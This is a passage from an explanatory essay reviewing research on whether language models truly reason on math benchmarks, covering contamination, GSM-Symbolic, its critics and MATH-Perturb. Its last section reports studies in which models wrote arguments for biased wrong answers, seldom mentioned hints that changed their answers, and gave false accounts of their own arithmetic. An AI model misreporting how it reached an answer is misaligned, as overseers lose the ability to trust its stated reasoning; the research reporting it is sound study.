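They also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had memorised part of the test. But the correlation was weak (a rank correlation of 0.36), and one of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. Developers can fit a model to a test without training it on the test questions, for example by writing similar practice problems or by releasing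 whichever version scores best.

The estimate that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K was too high, even allowing for contamination. Phi-3-medium has 14 billion parameters, about 700,000 times fewer, and it solved 85.4% of the new problems, which were written after the estimate appeared. Phi-2 had one of the larger drops in score but still solved half of them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that models fitted too closely to the test could still reason, but less well than their scores suggested.

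### Changing the names and numbers

Five months later, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) reached a much harsher conclusion in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also made a version with an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

In a well-known example of a problem with an irrelevant detail added, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

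| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current models can't do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. The two kinds of change should be considered separately because the first had a small effect and the second a large one.

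New names and numbers barely affected GPT-4o or o1-mini but lowered the scores of most small models by a few points. The Apple group also stressed how much the scores varied among the 50 versions. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that chance alone would produce variation of this size. If a model has a 75% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so scores from the high sixties to the low eighties are normal. Llama 3 8B Instruct's scores on the 50 versions ranged from about 69% to 81%.

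They also noticed that the new numbers were bigger. One original problem is about 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls, but its template uses between 100 and 500 toys and at least 85 bouncy balls. They tested Phi-3.5-mini on plain addition and estimated that the larger numbers would lower its accuracy on this template by 4.5 points, even if it always chose the right operations. Its accuracy over the whole set actually fell by 5.9 points. People also make more mistakes with bigger numbers, and we don't usually conclude from this that they can't reason.

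In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that the drops would not be statistically significant on their critics' assumptions, but they rejected those assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a problem about Sophie should also solve it when her name is changed, so it is wrong to treat each answer as a toss of a weighted coin. Gemma 2 9B, however, failed some renamed versions of problems it had solved. Their argument is a fair point about reliability, which Marcus and Davis had also demanded of GPT-3. It has less bearing on what models can do, because average scores hardly changed when only the names were different.

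Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the original models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Their statistical method allowed for some templates being harder than others. The change in accuracy was significant for only eight models, and for four of those it stopped being significant once they accounted for larger numbers in the problems. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the best explanation they found was patterns learned from training data. The original claim therefore seems to hold for a few small models but not for language models in general.

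### Five small kiwis

The losses caused by irrelevant clauses are harder to dismiss. GPT-4o's 32-point loss is far too large to be chance, and bigger numbers can't explain it, because the comparison problems also had new numbers. Some models did no better even after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause, though these examples helped some weaker models a good deal.

It is less clear what the models were doing wrong. School problems rarely contain useless numbers, so a solver may reasonably assume that each one matters. Some of the Apple clauses can also be read in more than one way. One problem asks how much more 10 loaves at $9 cost than 10 muffins at $3 "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't give these problems to people,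 so we can't tell how many would have done the same.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports a March 2026 retest of GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so the testers had Opus write new ones. Across all 945 new problems, the models' accuracy fell by amounts similar to those Apple had found. The testers then had another company's model, GPT-5.5, remove the problems whose added clause a sensible reader might take into account, such as one saying that a later review had changed three of a basketball player's three-point baskets to two-pointers. This left 117 problems, including one with a clause saying that four of the boys were brothers of some of the girls. On these, no model lost more than 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from chance.

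This suggests that ambiguity causes much of the effect, but the filter may have made the problems too easy. If a clause misleads language models into using it, it may also mislead GPT-5.5 into labeling it ambiguous. A second judge, Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, so misleading clauses are hard to distinguish from ambiguous ones. Still, the drops were indistinguishable from zero under either judge, while GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, had lost 32 points in the original test. Human answers to the same problems would be better evidence than another model's labels.

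The reasoning models already did better in 2024, when o1-preview lost 15 points and GPT-4o lost 32. When the Apple group lengthened problems by adding two relevant clauses, o1-preview still scored 94.0%, while Gemma 2 9B fell to 41.8%. The small model's fall fits the Apple group's view that it was matching patterns, but it also fits the simpler explanation that occasional mistakes compound over more steps.

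### Altered competition problems

Changing the numbers in a problem leaves the method the same. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) also changed problems so that the original method no longer works. They had 12 doctoral students write two variants of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, staying as close as possible to the original wording.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random to give presentations, and the solver must find the chance that those three are sitting next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the harder variant, the speakers have an order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second speaker must therefore be in the middle, which happens in a third of the cases where the three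 sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the variant wrong in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of those failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

| Model | Original | Same method works | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
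| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The last column mixes two effects, because the variants that need a new method are also harder, and a person would probably do worse on them too. To separate the effects, Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's mistakes on variants of problems it could otherwise solve. They attributed about 40% of these mistakes to memorised methods. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure was 25%. These are rough estimates from small samples, but they suggest that strong models sometimes apply a familiar method without checking that it fits.

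One model in the study had clearly memorised answers. MetaMath-13B, a smaller relative of the MetaMath model that passed 80% on GSM8K, solved 32.3% of problems from MATH's training set but only 5.2% from its test set. When Huang and colleagues slightly changed the training problems without changing the method needed to solve them, its score on them fell to 7.3%. Contamination on this scale is easy to detect, and o1-mini shows no sign of it.

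The estimate of 10³⁵ parameters was for a score of 40% on all of MATH, including its easy problems. On new problems based only on the hardest ones, o1-mini scored almost twice as high. This result is much better evidence that the progress on MATH was real than Lewkowycz and colleagues' check on Minerva, which covered only 20 altered problems.

GPT-4 mostly failed the renamed planning problems in 2023, but Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved them almost as often as the originals, so memory is an unlikely explanation for this gain too. It is even less likely to explain the 2025 Olympiad medals, since the problems were new, or the mathematical results of 2026, which nobody had proved before.

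### Are the written steps the real reasoning?

A model can solve a new problem and still give a false account of how it did so. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard in biased prompts. In one version, the right answer to every solved example was option (A). In another, the user suggested a wrong answer.

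The bias lowered accuracy by up to 36 points, and the models wrote arguments for the wrong answers. One question asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Normally the model explained that the phrase refers to the 18-yard box in soccer and answered yes. When the pattern of answers pointed to "implausible", it wrote that the phrase probably came from American football or golf. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

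Reasoning models disclose such influences only slightly more often. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked for cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

These results don't undermine the gains from chain-of-thought prompting. A model can follow a hint, or a run of (A)s, without writing anything down, but writing out the steps can help it solve a school problem with several steps. LaMDA gained nothing from writing its reasoning after the answer, so the steps must have contributed something when they came first. The two studies do show that a sensible-looking solution doesn't prove how the model reached its answer. This applies even to simple sums, as Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account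 of how it added 36 and 59.
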